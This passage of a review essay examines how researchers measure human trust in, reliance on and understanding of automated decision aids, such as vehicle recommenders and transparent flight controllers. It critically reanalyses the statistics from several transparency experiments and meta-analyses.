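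B is more accurate than A and has a higher d′ because it accepts nine more correct recommendations, but it catches no more errors. If the danger lies in accepting wrong advice, for instance because doing so could lead to the loss of a vehicle, B is no safer than A. C is exactly as accurate as B but catches nearly every error. Accuracy or d′ alone doesn't show this difference, so readers also need the hit rate and the correct rejection rate.

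With the fuller display in the vehicle experiment, the students had a higher d′ and a more negative c but caught no more errors, the same pattern as between A and B.

The formulas don't work for people who accept or reject everything, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. Tatasciore and colleagues use a common correction, which replaces a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n and a rate of 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of cases. In the example above, someone who always agrees would get a hit rate of 0.993 and a false alarm rate of 0.98, and so a d′ of about 0.42, even though this person has not told good advice from bad. This happens because there are fewer wrong recommendations than correct ones, so the correction lowers the false alarm rate more than the hit rate. Small differences in d′ therefore mean little when many participants agree with everything.

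An experiment with a realistically accurate system offers few chances to see whether people catch its errors. Each participant in Spillner and colleagues' experiment saw four wrong predictions, so their correct rejection rate could only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The vehicle experiment had 25 wrong recommendations for each display, but it needed 100 missions and a fairly unreliable program to get them.

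### Does stated trust predict reliance?

Spillner and colleagues also had their participants fill in a shortened version of Madsen and Gregor's Human-Computer Trust scale. The trust scores had a correlation of 0.25 with both the agreement rate and the switch rate. Spillner and colleagues point out that two measures of the same thing should normally have a correlation above 0.5 or even 0.7. They conclude that stated trust and reliance are related but distinct, and that researchers should measure both.

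The low correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. If every participant had had the same 73% chance of agreeing on each of the 15 cases, their agreement rates would still have varied randomly, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. The observed standard deviation was 0.125, so much of the difference between participants could be noise, which would lower the correlation.

Other results from the experiment support the conclusion better. Participants who said they knew more about the subject trusted the system more but did not follow its advice more. Trust was higher with explanations than without among those who answered before seeing the advice (3.34 against 3.20 on a 5-point scale), but lower among those who saw the advice immediately (3.09 against 3.25). Explanations had no clear effect on reliance in either group. Answering first made participants accept more wrong advice but by itself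 had no clear effect on trust.

Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, found no relationship between TOAST scores and reliance. Their 294 online participants sorted boxes of bullets and empty cartridge cases with the help of a program that was right either 90% or 60% of the time. In the last part of the experiment, they decided before each group of four boxes whether to sort by hand or leave it to the program. The penalty for a mistake varied from 1 to 100 points. More people sorted by hand when the penalty was higher, but the share ranged only from 56% to 69%.

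The study measured reliance by how steeply each participant's choices changed as the penalty rose, and this slope had a correlation of −0.03 with the final TOAST score. This is a strange measure, because a participant who always used the program and one who never did would both have a slope of zero. The correlation is therefore better evidence about whether trust predicts how people react to higher stakes than about whether it predicts reliance.

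TOAST scores responded to the program's quality at first. After the first part of the experiment, in which participants could overrule the program box by box, scores had fallen among those with the 60% program but not among those with the 90% program. After the second part, scores fell in both groups, although neither program had become less accurate.

Trust ratings may also be less closely related to compliance among experts than among novices. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* compared certified airport screeners with novices who used the same diagnostic aid. The certified screeners complied with the aid more often, although their trust ratings were not significantly different. Higher trust was associated with more compliance only among the novices. The groups were very small, with 12 certified screeners in this part of the analysis, so the study could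 easily have missed a link among the experts. It is also plausible that experts rely on their own skill, so their opinion of the aid matters less.

The choice of measure depends on its purpose. Hit and correct rejection rates matter most when the aim is to improve decisions. Asking staff is more useful when a manager wants to know whether they will accept a new system or switch it off.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

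Knowing how much people trust a system is not enough to tell whether they trust it to the right degree. The idea of calibrating trust goes back to Muir, who wrote in 1987 that supervisors must learn to match their trust to how trustworthy a system is. Lee and See distinguish three properties of well-matched trust:

- Calibration is whether the level of trust corresponds to what the system can do.
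- Resolution is how strongly trust changes when the system's capability changes.
- Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular parts of the system (functional specificity) or to particular moments and situations (temporal specificity).

Suppose that an operator works with three versions of the Recommender, which are right 50%, 75% and 100% of the time, and rates their trust in them at 70, 75 and 80 out of 100. Trust in the middle version is well calibrated, but resolution is poor because a large difference in reliability produces only a small difference in trust. The operator overtrusts the worst version and undertrusts the best. An operator whose trust has functional specificity might trust the Recommender's fuel figures but not its handling of weather, and one whose trust has temporal specificity would trust it less on rainy days.

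Researchers define trust calibration differently. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, define it as deciding whether to trust each recommendation. This is closer to what Lee and See call temporal specificity. A person could be good at it without knowing how reliable the system is overall.

The properties also need different experiments. Calibration in the narrow sense is the hardest to test with a questionnaire, because nobody can say which score on a 7-point scale is correct for a system that is right 75% of the time. Researchers can instead ask people to estimate the percentage, but this measures their belief about reliability, which is only one of the things trust depends on.

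A common alternative is to test resolution by giving people systems with different reliabilities and checking whether they trust the more reliable ones more. The operator with scores of 70, 75 and 80 would pass this test, despite being badly wrong about two of the three systems.

Measuring the specificity of trust requires repeated measurements. The students in the vehicle experiment rated their trust once, after 100 missions, and a single rating cannot show whether they trusted the bad recommendations less than the good ones. d′, which is calculated from their decisions on each mission, measures whether they relied on the bad ones less.

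### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are different concepts but that researchers measure them in largely the same way. A typical experiment varies how trustworthy a system is and counts how often people follow it. Spillner and colleagues measure trust and reliance separately, but they too judge calibration by reliance. Because answering first increased overreliance, they say they cannot confirm that it improves trust calibration, and they do not use their trust ratings to reach this conclusion.

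The objection matters in practice. One operator may accept Plan A because the Recommender has been reliable, and another because 25 seconds is too short to do the arithmetic, but the agreement rate is the same for both. A better display of the program's reasoning might help the second operator, whereas evidence of its track record would not.

Benk and Sokol also object more generally that trust calibration assumes someone can say whether the advice was correct and that the goals and options are already settled. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches, and a decision aid recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker's trust was justified, since the aid was right about the distance, but distance was the wrong basis for the decision,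 and waiting or turning back might have been better. Benk and Sokol accept trust calibration for well-defined "small-world" problems that meet these assumptions, but think researchers have applied it to medicine, law and investment without checking whether the assumptions hold.

The best reply is to give the concept a better formal definition. Benk and Sokol discuss one by Guo and colleagues, who use statistical decision theory to compare people's reliance with that of an ideal decision-maker.

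If all mistakes are equally serious, the value of c that gives the most correct decisions is the natural logarithm of the ratio of wrong to correct recommendations, divided by d′. For User A in the worked example, this benchmark is ln(25/75)/1.10, or about −1.00. A's actual c is −0.29, so A rejects too much advice. With the same d′ and the better c, A would accept about 70 correct recommendations and reject only eight wrong ones, and would be right 79% of the time instead of 75%. But if accepting wrong advice is three times as serious as rejecting correct advice, the best c is 0, and A accepts too much advice. Whether the same behavior counts as relying too much or too little therefore depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

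This benchmark resolves the complaint about measurement for tasks like the choice between two vehicles, where the experimenters know the right answer and can set the penalty for each mistake. It defines "appropriate reliance" precisely without measuring trust. A designer with such a task can judge reliance against the benchmark and use trust ratings to help explain why people fall short of it.

Benk and Sokol rightly answer that the benchmark works only because someone has already defined the problem. In the vehicle experiment, the experimenters set the percentage weights. On a real mission somebody has to choose them, and an operator could trust the Recommender to the right degree and still send the wrong vehicle because the weights were wrong. Benk and Sokol would judge such decisions by how well people framed the problem and chose a strategy. They admit that this is difficult, since few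 people would call the hiker's choice a success after the head injury, even if the reasoning was sound.

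## Checking what users know about the system and the situation

An operator who sends the wrong vehicle may have trusted the Recommender too much, but may also not have known how it reaches its advice or what was happening in the task. A display can improve one kind of knowledge without the other, so researchers test knowledge of the system and knowledge of the situation separately.

### Knowledge of the system

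The simplest test is to ask questions that have right answers. An experimenter could ask which conditions the Recommender counted on the last mission, or whether it would have recommended the other vehicle if there had been no rain. The question about rain is the better test because the operator has to work out the answer, which isn't on the screen. But experimenters have to write new questions for every system, which makes studies hard to compare. An operator may also answer correctly afterwards without having used the knowledge during the mission, with only 25 seconds to decide.

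It is easier to ask people how well they think they understand. Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman (2022), in *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, did this with 247 online participants, who chose where to send delivery trucks to earn the most money. Each participant worked on four maps, each with a plan from a different simulated program. The plans earned 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of the best possible score. Participants checked each plan and could change it. Before they started, some read a short text about how the programs worked, some saw a flowchart or annotated example tables, and the rest received no explanation.

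At the end, everyone looked at all three explanations and rated how well they understood each one, from −3 to +3. The text had the highest average (1.77), followed by the tables (1.64) and the flowchart (1.21). About 40% of participants also ranked the text first. In their written comments, however, more of them favoured the tables (39.7%) than the text (32.4%). The flowchart did worst in both the ratings and the comments, so the evidence against it is stronger than the evidence for text over tables. Frame and colleagues write in their abstract that trust was also strongest with the text, but they give no figures for this. They also don't report whether people who had read an explanation planned better routes than people who had not.

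These ratings show how easy an explanation felt, not whether people could use it. Other results from the same experiment are a reason to be careful with self-ratings. Participants who called themselves familiar with algorithms trusted the programs more (a correlation of 0.25) but made worse plans (−0.34). Those who called themselves familiar with route planning showed a similar pattern. Frame and colleagues suspect that these people trusted bad plans too much. Some online participants may also have exaggerated what they knew.

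Participants trusted the 40% program less than the perfect one, so they did notice which programs were bad. Even so, their own plans were worse whenever the program's plan was less than perfect, including at 80%. Frame and colleagues think participants stayed too close to the program's plan.

A third way to test system knowledge is to put errors into the display and see who notices. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff and colleagues did this with 142 students, using a version of the vehicle task with a 60-second limit. One group saw no extra information. The medium group saw bar graphs of the program's final score for each vehicle, and the high group also saw how the program had calculated the scores. Everyone completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without.

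The graphs contained an error on about a third of the missions. After choosing a vehicle, students in the medium and high groups had three seconds to mark the information as "Accurate" or "Inaccurate". As in the earlier vehicle experiment, some errors did not change which vehicle was better, so a student could be right both to accept the recommendation and to mark the information as inaccurate. This lets researchers measure what people noticed separately from what they decided.

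Students judged the information correctly 94% of the time without a recommendation and 93% of the time with one, a statistically significant difference (p = .04). Gegoff and colleagues take this as a sign that people examine a display less closely when the system also tells them what to do, which fits the idea of automation bias. But the difference is less than one mission in 60, and both scores are well above the 65% or so that a student would get by always clicking "Accurate". Recommendations also raised the share of correct vehicle choices from 85% to 89%, so the small loss in noticing errors is no reason to withhold them for this task.

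The loss could be larger at work, because the students knew they would have to judge the information after every mission and so had more reason to check it than an operator who is never asked. The score also combines two mistakes, missing an error and suspecting correct information, and a designer would want to know which became more common.

### Knowledge of the situation

The best-known test of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988. The experimenter freezes a simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict, hides the display and asks questions that cover Endsley's three levels of situation awareness (perception, comprehension and projection). The experimenter then compares the answers with the actual state of the simulation.

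Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, used SAGAT with US Army aviators who were doing several tasks at once while automation took over some of them. To test perception, the researchers asked, for example, which lights were on. To test comprehension, they asked which tasks the automation had performed in the last round, and to test projection, they asked how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating.

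SAGAT tests what people know during the task, so it does not depend on their memory of the whole session or on how aware they think they were. But it needs a simulation that can stop, and each stop interrupts the work. People also score better if they memorise things they could normally look up. A good operator might not memorise a vehicle's fuel figure because it is always on the screen.

The choice of questions matters most. An early experiment at the US Army Research Laboratory shows why. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, tested displays based on the SAT model a year after its publication. Their 45 students monitored a simulated robot vehicle that accompanied a squad of soldiers. One group saw only the robot's current resources, such as its battery. A second group also saw zones on the map that helped or endangered the robot. A third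 group also saw how certain this information was and what resources the robot expected to have at the end. At each stop the students answered questions, and their average scores included these:

| Question | Status only | Zones added | Predictions and uncertainty added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources are currently green? | 92% | 86% | 87% |
| Which resources were last reduced? | 79% | 87% | 76% |
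| What type of hazard did the robot last go through? | 37% | 79% | 81% |
| Why were the resources reduced? | 31% | 86% | 79% |

The large differences are in the last two questions, and they mean very little because the status-only group had never seen the hazards, so its right answer was "I don't know". Boyce and colleagues decided that this was unfair and left these questions out when they compared all three groups. On the remaining four questions, the groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76%. The groups differed significantly in a combined statistical test (p = .014), but not on any single question. Workload did not differ. Boyce and colleagues count these results as partial support for their prediction that awareness would rise with each level of transparency, although the averages do not rise.

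If experimenters ask about information that only one display contains, people using that display are bound to score better. But limiting the questions to what every display contains tests knowledge that the extra information was never meant to improve. One solution is to ask everyone a question that matters for the task and that people could answer without the extra information, but with more effort. In the vehicle task, the experimenter could ask which vehicle would arrive first. Operators can work this out with either display, and the fuller one should make it easier.

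Researchers can also ask people to rate their own awareness instead of testing it. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate ten items from 1 to 7 after the task, covering how much attention the task demanded, how much attention they had available, and how well they understood the situation. Researchers usually add the scores for available attention and understanding, then subtract the score for demand. SART is quick, needs no simulator and doesn't interrupt the task. But people cannot report what they failed to notice. Demand also lowers the score, so someone who knew everything but found the task hard can score lower than someone who found it easy.

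SAGAT and SART can give different results for the same display. van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 transparency experiments, nine of which measured situation awareness. In one experiment that used both, SAGAT scores improved with transparency but SART scores did not. The reviewers suggest that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness rather than the awareness itself.

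Across the nine studies, transparency either improved situation awareness or made no difference. Even among experiments with the Army's squad robot, a fuller display improved understanding and prediction in one but not in others.

### Workload ratings

Gaining any of this extra knowledge may take more mental effort. Researchers usually measure this effort with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration after a task. They often average the six ratings into one score from 0 to 100.

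The average NASA-TLX score can be misleading when its subscales move in different directions or for odd reasons. van de Merwe and colleagues describe a study in which scores rose with transparency mainly because participants reported more physical demand. The researchers thought participants might have counted reading more text as physical work. People also rate a whole session from memory, so a short overload in the middle may hardly affect the score.

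Other methods collect ratings during the task. In the Instantaneous Self-Assessment (ISA), which Vogl and colleagues used, a light and a tone prompted the aviators every 30 seconds to rate their workload from 1 to 10. Air traffic researchers use the Air Traffic Workload Input Technique (ATWIT), in which controllers press a numbered key at regular intervals. These methods can show peaks in workload that a questionnaire at the end would average out. But each prompt takes some attention, and a very busy person may not answer, so ratings may be missing from the hardest moments. Vogl and colleagues therefore recorded missed prompts and how long each answer took.

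Some researchers track people's eyes, because longer fixations can mean that people are processing more information. Two studies in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues measured fixations. Fixations grew longer in one study as the researchers added a robot's motives, predictions and uncertainty to the display, but did not change in the other. Only two studies in the review found that transparency increased workload by any measure, and the others found no change or a decrease.

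### Showing an AI planner's inputs

A display can also help with both kinds of knowledge by showing people the information that the system used. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) tested this online with a simulated Mars landing. Participants commanded a spacecraft in orbit and decided whether to land a probe or abort. An "AI Mission Computer" proposed a path for the probe, and participants judged the path from six charts. The computer then revealed whether it would land, before participants made their final decision. The researchers had fixed the computer's answers in advance.

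The computer's judgement depended on the positions of navigation satellites, dust storms and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. A third of the participants never saw these conditions. Another third saw them before judging the path, and the rest saw them and also answered a multiple-choice question about each, such as which satellite was closest to Mars. The researchers asked these comprehension questions to make people take in the information rather than to test them. A study that uses such questions as a test may therefore change what people know by asking them.

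In the first phase of the experiment, with 90 people, the computer was always right. In the second, with another 90, it was right 60% of the time and failed in certain weather. Participants did not know this.

Srivastava and colleagues measured "shared situation awareness" by how often participants' judgement of the path matched the computer's before they saw its answer. With the perfect computer, people who had not seen the conditions agreed with it in about 60–85% of cases, and those who had seen them agreed in about 80–95% (p = .0001). After the computer revealed its answer, all groups agreed with it about 90% of the time. People who had not seen the conditions therefore reached almost the same decisions, but more often by changing their minds to follow the computer.

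When the computer was right only 60% of the time, seeing the inputs no longer had a significant effect on initial agreement. It is hard to say what the effect should have been, because a participant could reach the 60% agreement that Srivastava and colleagues treat as ideal while agreeing in the wrong cases. They themselves call agreement a crude measure of awareness. The final decisions are better evidence. When the computer was wrong, people who had seen the inputs followed it less often (p = .0006), although they still followed it in roughly 40% of those cases.

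The researchers believe that the inputs helped people understand when the computer fails. This is possible because the computer failed in certain weather and the weather was among the inputs. But the participants may have seen a dust storm and concluded that landing was dangerous, without learning anything about the computer. The researchers could have helped to separate these explanations by asking participants afterwards about when the computer made mistakes.

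In both phases, people who saw the inputs reported more effort and mental demand. They reported less frustration than people who did not see the inputs when the computer was always right, but the difference was not significant when it often failed. Their trust in the computer's abilities did not change significantly. Half the participants also had to mark each of the six charts as good, bad or maybe. This tended to make the task more demanding and frustrating, and did not significantly improve their decisions. The extra effort on the inputs seems worthwhile in this task, but the participants had no time limit and nothing else to do.

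### A transparent controller for Army aviators

In the study by Vogl and colleagues, 24 aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours did four tasks at once in a desktop simulation. They turned off warning lights, followed radio instructions, kept a moving circle on a target and balanced fuel between tanks. A controller estimated their workload from a model of how much the current tasks interfered with each other. It moved to automate a task when the estimate rose too high, and to give one back when the estimate fell too low. The automation scored about 80% on most tasks, slightly better than a novice.

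Each aviator worked for ten minutes under each of four conditions. The transparent display had an extra panel that showed the estimated workload and the limits at which the controller would act, and let the aviator adjust some of its settings. The opaque display had only the switches for automating each task. In the voluntary conditions, the controller made a suggestion by changing a switch's colour, and the aviator decided whether to follow it. In the forced conditions, it took over or returned a task without asking.

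Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display increased workload and that the opaque display gave better comprehension and projection. They recommend opaque displays with voluntary handovers by default, and transparency for training or on request. The effects, reported as η², look large. Here η² is roughly the share of variation a factor explains once differences between people are set aside, and researchers often call 0.14 large. Transparency had an η² of 0.35 for workload (p = .002) and 0.29 for situation awareness (p = .005). The handover method had an η² of 0.58 for situation awareness (p < .001).

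These figures come from analyses that combine many measures, such as ratings, task scores, heart activity and eye movements. They can show that the conditions differed, but the separate measures are a better guide to how:

| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGAT comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| SAGAT projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
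| Self-rated understanding in SART (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 4.22 | 4.33 | 4.43 |
| NASA-TLX workload (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| ISA workload (1 to 10) | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

Neither workload rating differed significantly between the displays. The difference in the combined analysis came mainly from multitasking efficiency and the warning lights. Vogl and colleagues write that the panel made both worse, but they had reversed the sign of the performance scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload. With the original sign restored, the scores for both are better with the panel. The evidence that transparency raised workload is therefore weak.

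The projection scores don't fit the conclusion either. They were much higher with the transparent display, and Vogl and colleagues state that higher scores mean better awareness. Elsewhere in the report they credit transparency with supporting projection. They may have scored some answers by their distance from the truth, which would make low scores better, but their description doesn't make this clear. The projection question about the next workload prompt also has little to do with what the automation would do next.

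Only comprehension was clearly better with the opaque display. The gap was 0.13 when the controller took over by force and 0.03 when the aviators decided, so how the handover happened mattered more than the display. The questions may partly explain this, because people who have just pressed the switch to automate a task will find it easier to remember which tasks were automated. The aviators' ratings of their own understanding did not match these results, and were lowest in the condition with the best comprehension, although the differences between the ratings were not significant.

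The trust results also depended on the handover method (η² = 0.34, p = .002) but not clearly on transparency (p = .098). The aviators' answers to the TOAST trust questionnaire did not differ significantly between conditions, and the panel did not make them feel they understood the system better. After correction for the number of tests, the only individual measure that differed was how long they watched the fuel task while it was automated. In the forced conditions, they spent 18% of their viewing time on it with the opaque display and 33% with the transparent one, compared with 12% and 14% in the voluntary conditions. Vogl and colleagues interpret less watching as more trust and call that trust better calibrated. But the automation made many mistakes, so less watching could also be complacency.

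The study has other limits that its researchers acknowledge. It had 24 participants, short sessions and only two transparency levels, and its desktop simulation left out the stress and motion of real flight. A larger problem for designers of decision support is that the panel showed the state of a controller that takes over tasks, along with its limits for doing so. This tells a pilot why a task is being transferred, but not why one route or vehicle is better than another, so the study offers little evidence about explaining recommendations. The panel also let pilots adjust settings, so its effects may come partly from the extra control.

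### When extra information competes for attention

With the panel open, aviators in the Army study looked back at the tracking and fuel tasks less often. This is the study's clearest sign that the panel competed for their attention. Their tracking was no worse, so they apparently had attention to spare, but they might have less on a harder flight.

Extra information adds least to people's decision time and workload when it replaces work they would otherwise do themselves. In the vehicle experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, students took an average of 19.9 seconds to reach a correct decision with the medium display and 15.7 with the high display. The high group also rated their workload lower (52.9 against 59.3). The high display contained more information, but students could check each step of the calculation on the graph, whereas those with the medium display had to redo the sum to check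 the final score. The group with no extra information was fastest, at 14.2 seconds, but it did not have to judge whether the graphs were accurate, which may explain part of the gap.

Where information appears and what it covers also matter. van de Merwe and colleagues describe three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear control room operators. In two of them, displays showed the automation's activity next to the equipment it controlled, among other places, and operators found their tasks less complex. In the second experiment, operators also reported better situation awareness when spoken messages covered what had failed and why, but not when the messages covered only what had failed. The third experiment used separate displays for an automated system that ran the whole plant. Workload did not change, but operators noticed fewer deviations and checked less information.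 The automation also differed from that in the first two experiments, so the separate displays may not be the only cause.

Even information that people read and understand may not help if they already know enough. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* tested an aid for finding a hostile ship and working out what it was doing. Showing the aid's reasoning affected how long people took, so they had processed it, but it did not make them more accurate. When they picked the right ship, they also identified its behaviour correctly 93% of the time, which left little for an explanation to improve. Alternatively, remembering the ships' earlier movements may have left people too little capacity to use the reasoning. A comprehension test would help distinguish these possibilities. If people can explain the aid's reasoning but do no better, the information was probably unnecessary. If they read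 it and still cannot explain it, the designer should try a simpler display or show it when users are less busy.

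## What showing more of the reasoning does to trust and decisions

Even people who can explain an aid's reasoning may not use its advice any better. The most consistent evidence comes from the vehicle task, in which researchers at the University of Western Australia compared low-transparency and high-transparency screens in six experiments. With the high-transparency screens, students accepted more of the Recommender's correct advice but did not reject more of its wrong advice.

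### Six vehicle experiments combined

In 2025, Tatasciore and colleagues averaged the differences between the two screens across the experiments, giving more weight to more precise results and allowing the true effect to vary between experiments. On average, the high screen raised the hit rate, d′, trust and ratings of usability, and lowered workload and the time students took to reach a correct decision. The correct rejection rate did not change reliably, and c became more negative, so students leaned further towards agreeing.

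Two of the six experiments were new. In both, the Recommender was right 80% of the time, and students could choose the screen in one block of missions. The table shows the results for the two fixed screens alongside the combined result. Effect sizes are in Cohen's d, the difference between means measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Cohen's d is a different measure from d′.

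| Effect of the high screen | Six experiments combined | First new experiment (73 students) | Second new experiment (88 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | higher | 92% against 88% (d = 0.43) | higher (d = 0.46) |
| Correct rejection rate | no reliable change | no reliable change | no reliable change |
| d′ | higher | no reliable change | unclear (p = .07) |
| Lean towards agreeing | stronger | stronger (d = 0.54) | unclear (p = .050) |
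| Time for a correct decision | shorter | no reliable change | shorter (d = 0.27) |

The gain is modest. With a hit rate of 92% instead of 88%, users accept one or two more of every 40 correct recommendations.

In the first new experiment, the high-transparency screen seems to have made students more willing to agree with the advice but no better at judging it. Tatasciore and colleagues suspect that the design was partly responsible. Students saw each mission for six seconds before the advice appeared, and the two screens came in random order, which may have kept students from developing a routine for reading the fuller one. The second new experiment dropped the preview and gave each screen its own block of 50 missions, and the effect on d′ was closer to that in the four earlier experiments.

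Practice seems to matter too. In the second new experiment, the high screen made no difference to students who used it in their first block. In the last block, students with the high screen had a higher d′ than those with the low screen (d = 0.60) and made correct decisions faster (d = 0.66). Each comparison involved only about 30 students per screen, but a designer who tests a detailed display for ten minutes could easily miss its benefit.

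The hit rate rose while the correct rejection rate stayed the same, which suggests that users became better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones, not just more willing to agree. For example, if a user who accepts 88% of the correct recommendations and 30% of the wrong ones becomes more willing to agree while d′ stays the same, a hit rate of 92% comes with accepting about 38% of the wrong ones. But with 80% reliability, 50 missions contain only ten wrong recommendations, so a small rise in how often users accept them would be hard to detect.

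All six experiments also came from one research group and used the same task, and most of the participants were students. They are good evidence about what this screen does for beginners, but weaker evidence about transparency in general.

### Reliable and unreliable aids

Showing more of the reasoning could matter most when users have good reason to doubt the advice. Gegoff and colleagues tested this in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* with 193 people, who each did 120 missions with a Recommender that was right either 65% or 90% of the time. The experimenters left out the low screen because it had done badly in earlier studies. Half the participants saw the medium screen, which showed the program's final scores but not the calculation, and the other half saw the high screen.

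With the medium screen, the hit rate was much lower for the 65% program than for the 90% program (d = 1.06), but the rates were similar with the high screen. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that the high screen prevents the extra disuse that an unreliable aid usually causes.

That conclusion depends on an unusual definition of a hit, which required participants both to choose the right vehicle and to judge correctly whether the program's information was accurate. The 65% program gave inaccurate information on 42 missions and the 90% program on only 12, but sometimes the recommended vehicle was still the right one. Participants who accepted good advice but missed an error in the calculation did not score a hit, even though they had used the advice. Errors are harder to find on the medium screen, where the user has to redo the sum, so some of the apparent disuse may come from errors that people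 missed.

The high screen did not prevent misuse. People with that screen rejected 76% of the wrong recommendations from the 65% program but only 65% of those from the 90% program. With the 90% program, people with the medium screen rejected about as many (67%). Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people look less closely at the reasoning of a system that is nearly always right. Participants decided faster with the 90% program (14.3 seconds against 17.2), which fits this idea. However, the drop from 76% to 65% is only just significant, and the 90% program gave each person at most 12 wrong recommendations.

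Participants gave the 90% reliable program an average trust rating of 3.14 out of 5 and the 65% reliable program 2.30. The transparency of the screen made no clear difference to trust, perhaps because everyone saw after each mission whether the Recommender had been right.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern for reliance in a very different task. In *The Impact of AI Transparency and Reliability on Human-AI Collaborative Decision-Making*, they asked 54 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from facts such as age, education and working hours. A program also made a prediction, which was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. One group saw only the program's prediction. Another also saw the two facts that had most influenced the prediction, with graphs showing, for example, how many people at each education level earned more than $50,000. A third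 group saw all this and the program's confidence in its prediction.

At 60% reliability, both groups with explanations accepted more of the correct predictions than the group without, and did not accept significantly more of the wrong ones. At 75% and 90%, the explanations made no significant difference. They did not help people reject wrong predictions at any level of reliability. People with the fullest display took longer to make correct rejections, so they may have thought harder about them without finding more errors.

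Wang and colleagues conclude that transparency can encourage reliance on a poor system without raising the risk of over-reliance. This is too strong, because each group had only 18 people and each person saw only 20 predictions at each reliability level. At 90% reliability, only two of those predictions were wrong, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large increase in over-reliance.

Both studies may have found more benefit at low reliability because people accept most of the good advice from a reliable system anyway, which leaves little for an explanation to improve. But Gegoff and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a simulated swarm of vehicles in which transparency increased accuracy and trust, and the benefit was no greater at 70% reliability than at 90%.

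### High stakes, time pressure and other tasks

Mistakes in laboratory studies usually have minor consequences. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) raised the stakes by making some decisions affect participants' pay more than others. Participants chose vehicles for missions and could, for a small penalty, check the aid's advice with a calculator.

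On high-risk decisions, people used the calculator more, rejected more of the wrong advice and reported a higher workload. Greater transparency did not make decisions more accurate or change workload, but people with the more transparent aid checked its advice less and no longer took extra time over high-risk decisions. Loft and colleagues count the time saved and the reduced checking as benefits, and they are right if the display replaces a calculation that people would otherwise do. For decisions that put lives at risk, a designer may prefer people to take the extra time.

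Higher stakes do not always make people more careful. In the first of the two new vehicle experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues raised the stakes in the same way and found no effect on hit rate, correct rejection rate or d′. Students who risk only a few dollars are also poor stand-ins for operators responsible for a crew's lives.

Transparency does not seem to make up for difficult working conditions either. Tatasciore and colleagues describe two earlier experiments, one with high time pressure and one in which people had other tasks to do at the same time. Both conditions made people use the advice less accurately, and the high-transparency screen did not reduce this loss of accuracy. One of the six combined experiments also varied the time available, and d′ was higher with the high-transparency screen there too. Hurried operators may still do better with more information, but they also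 need enough time.

### Why the reviews disagree

Reviews of the wider literature have reached different conclusions. Van de Merwe and colleagues compared 17 experiments in safety-critical fields without statistically pooling the results. They found that performance generally tended to be better with more transparency, without extra workload, when people responded to a system's proposals or supervised it.

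Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) did a meta-analysis of 81 studies. According to Pharmer and colleagues, they found a large gain in accuracy, a medium gain in speed and more reliance on the automation.

One analysis in Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* pools ten experiments and does not establish that transparency improves task performance on average.

*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it.

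Much of the disagreement comes from which comparisons each review allowed. Sargent and colleagues counted very different things as transparency, including the raw data behind the advice, the system's confidence and instructions about its algorithm. Rajabiyazdi sorted experiments by how many types of information they added, which makes the studies in each group more alike but leaves fewer of them. Of the 46 experiments that qualified, 30 measured task performance, and only ten went into the example analysis. An average from ten varied experiments is uncertain, so failing to establish a gain does not show that there is none.

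The reviews may also measure different kinds of improvement. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time and a user accepts 80% of its advice, good or bad. The user will be right in 74% of cases. If a persuasive display makes the same user accept 95% of all advice, accuracy rises to 86%, although the user still cannot tell good advice from bad. A review that looks only at accuracy would count this as a success. Sargent, Walters and Wickens also examined what happened when the automation failed, so greater agreement probably does not fully explain their result. Still, designers who worry about misuse need to know the correct rejection rate, which cannot be read from an average gain in accuracy.

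Publication bias could make transparency look more beneficial than it is, because researchers are less likely to publish experiments that find no effect. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed this bias, and some studies had not reported their data in a form that a meta-analysis could use. Tatasciore and colleagues included their two weaker new experiments in their combined analysis to guard against this bias.

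Atf and Lewis examine trust, which a display can raise without improving decisions. They conclude that explainability helps to build trust but is not the main factor. An average over many studies is a poor guide to a particular system, where an explanation could raise trust considerably, have no effect on it or reduce it. A reduction would be appropriate if users had overrated the system.

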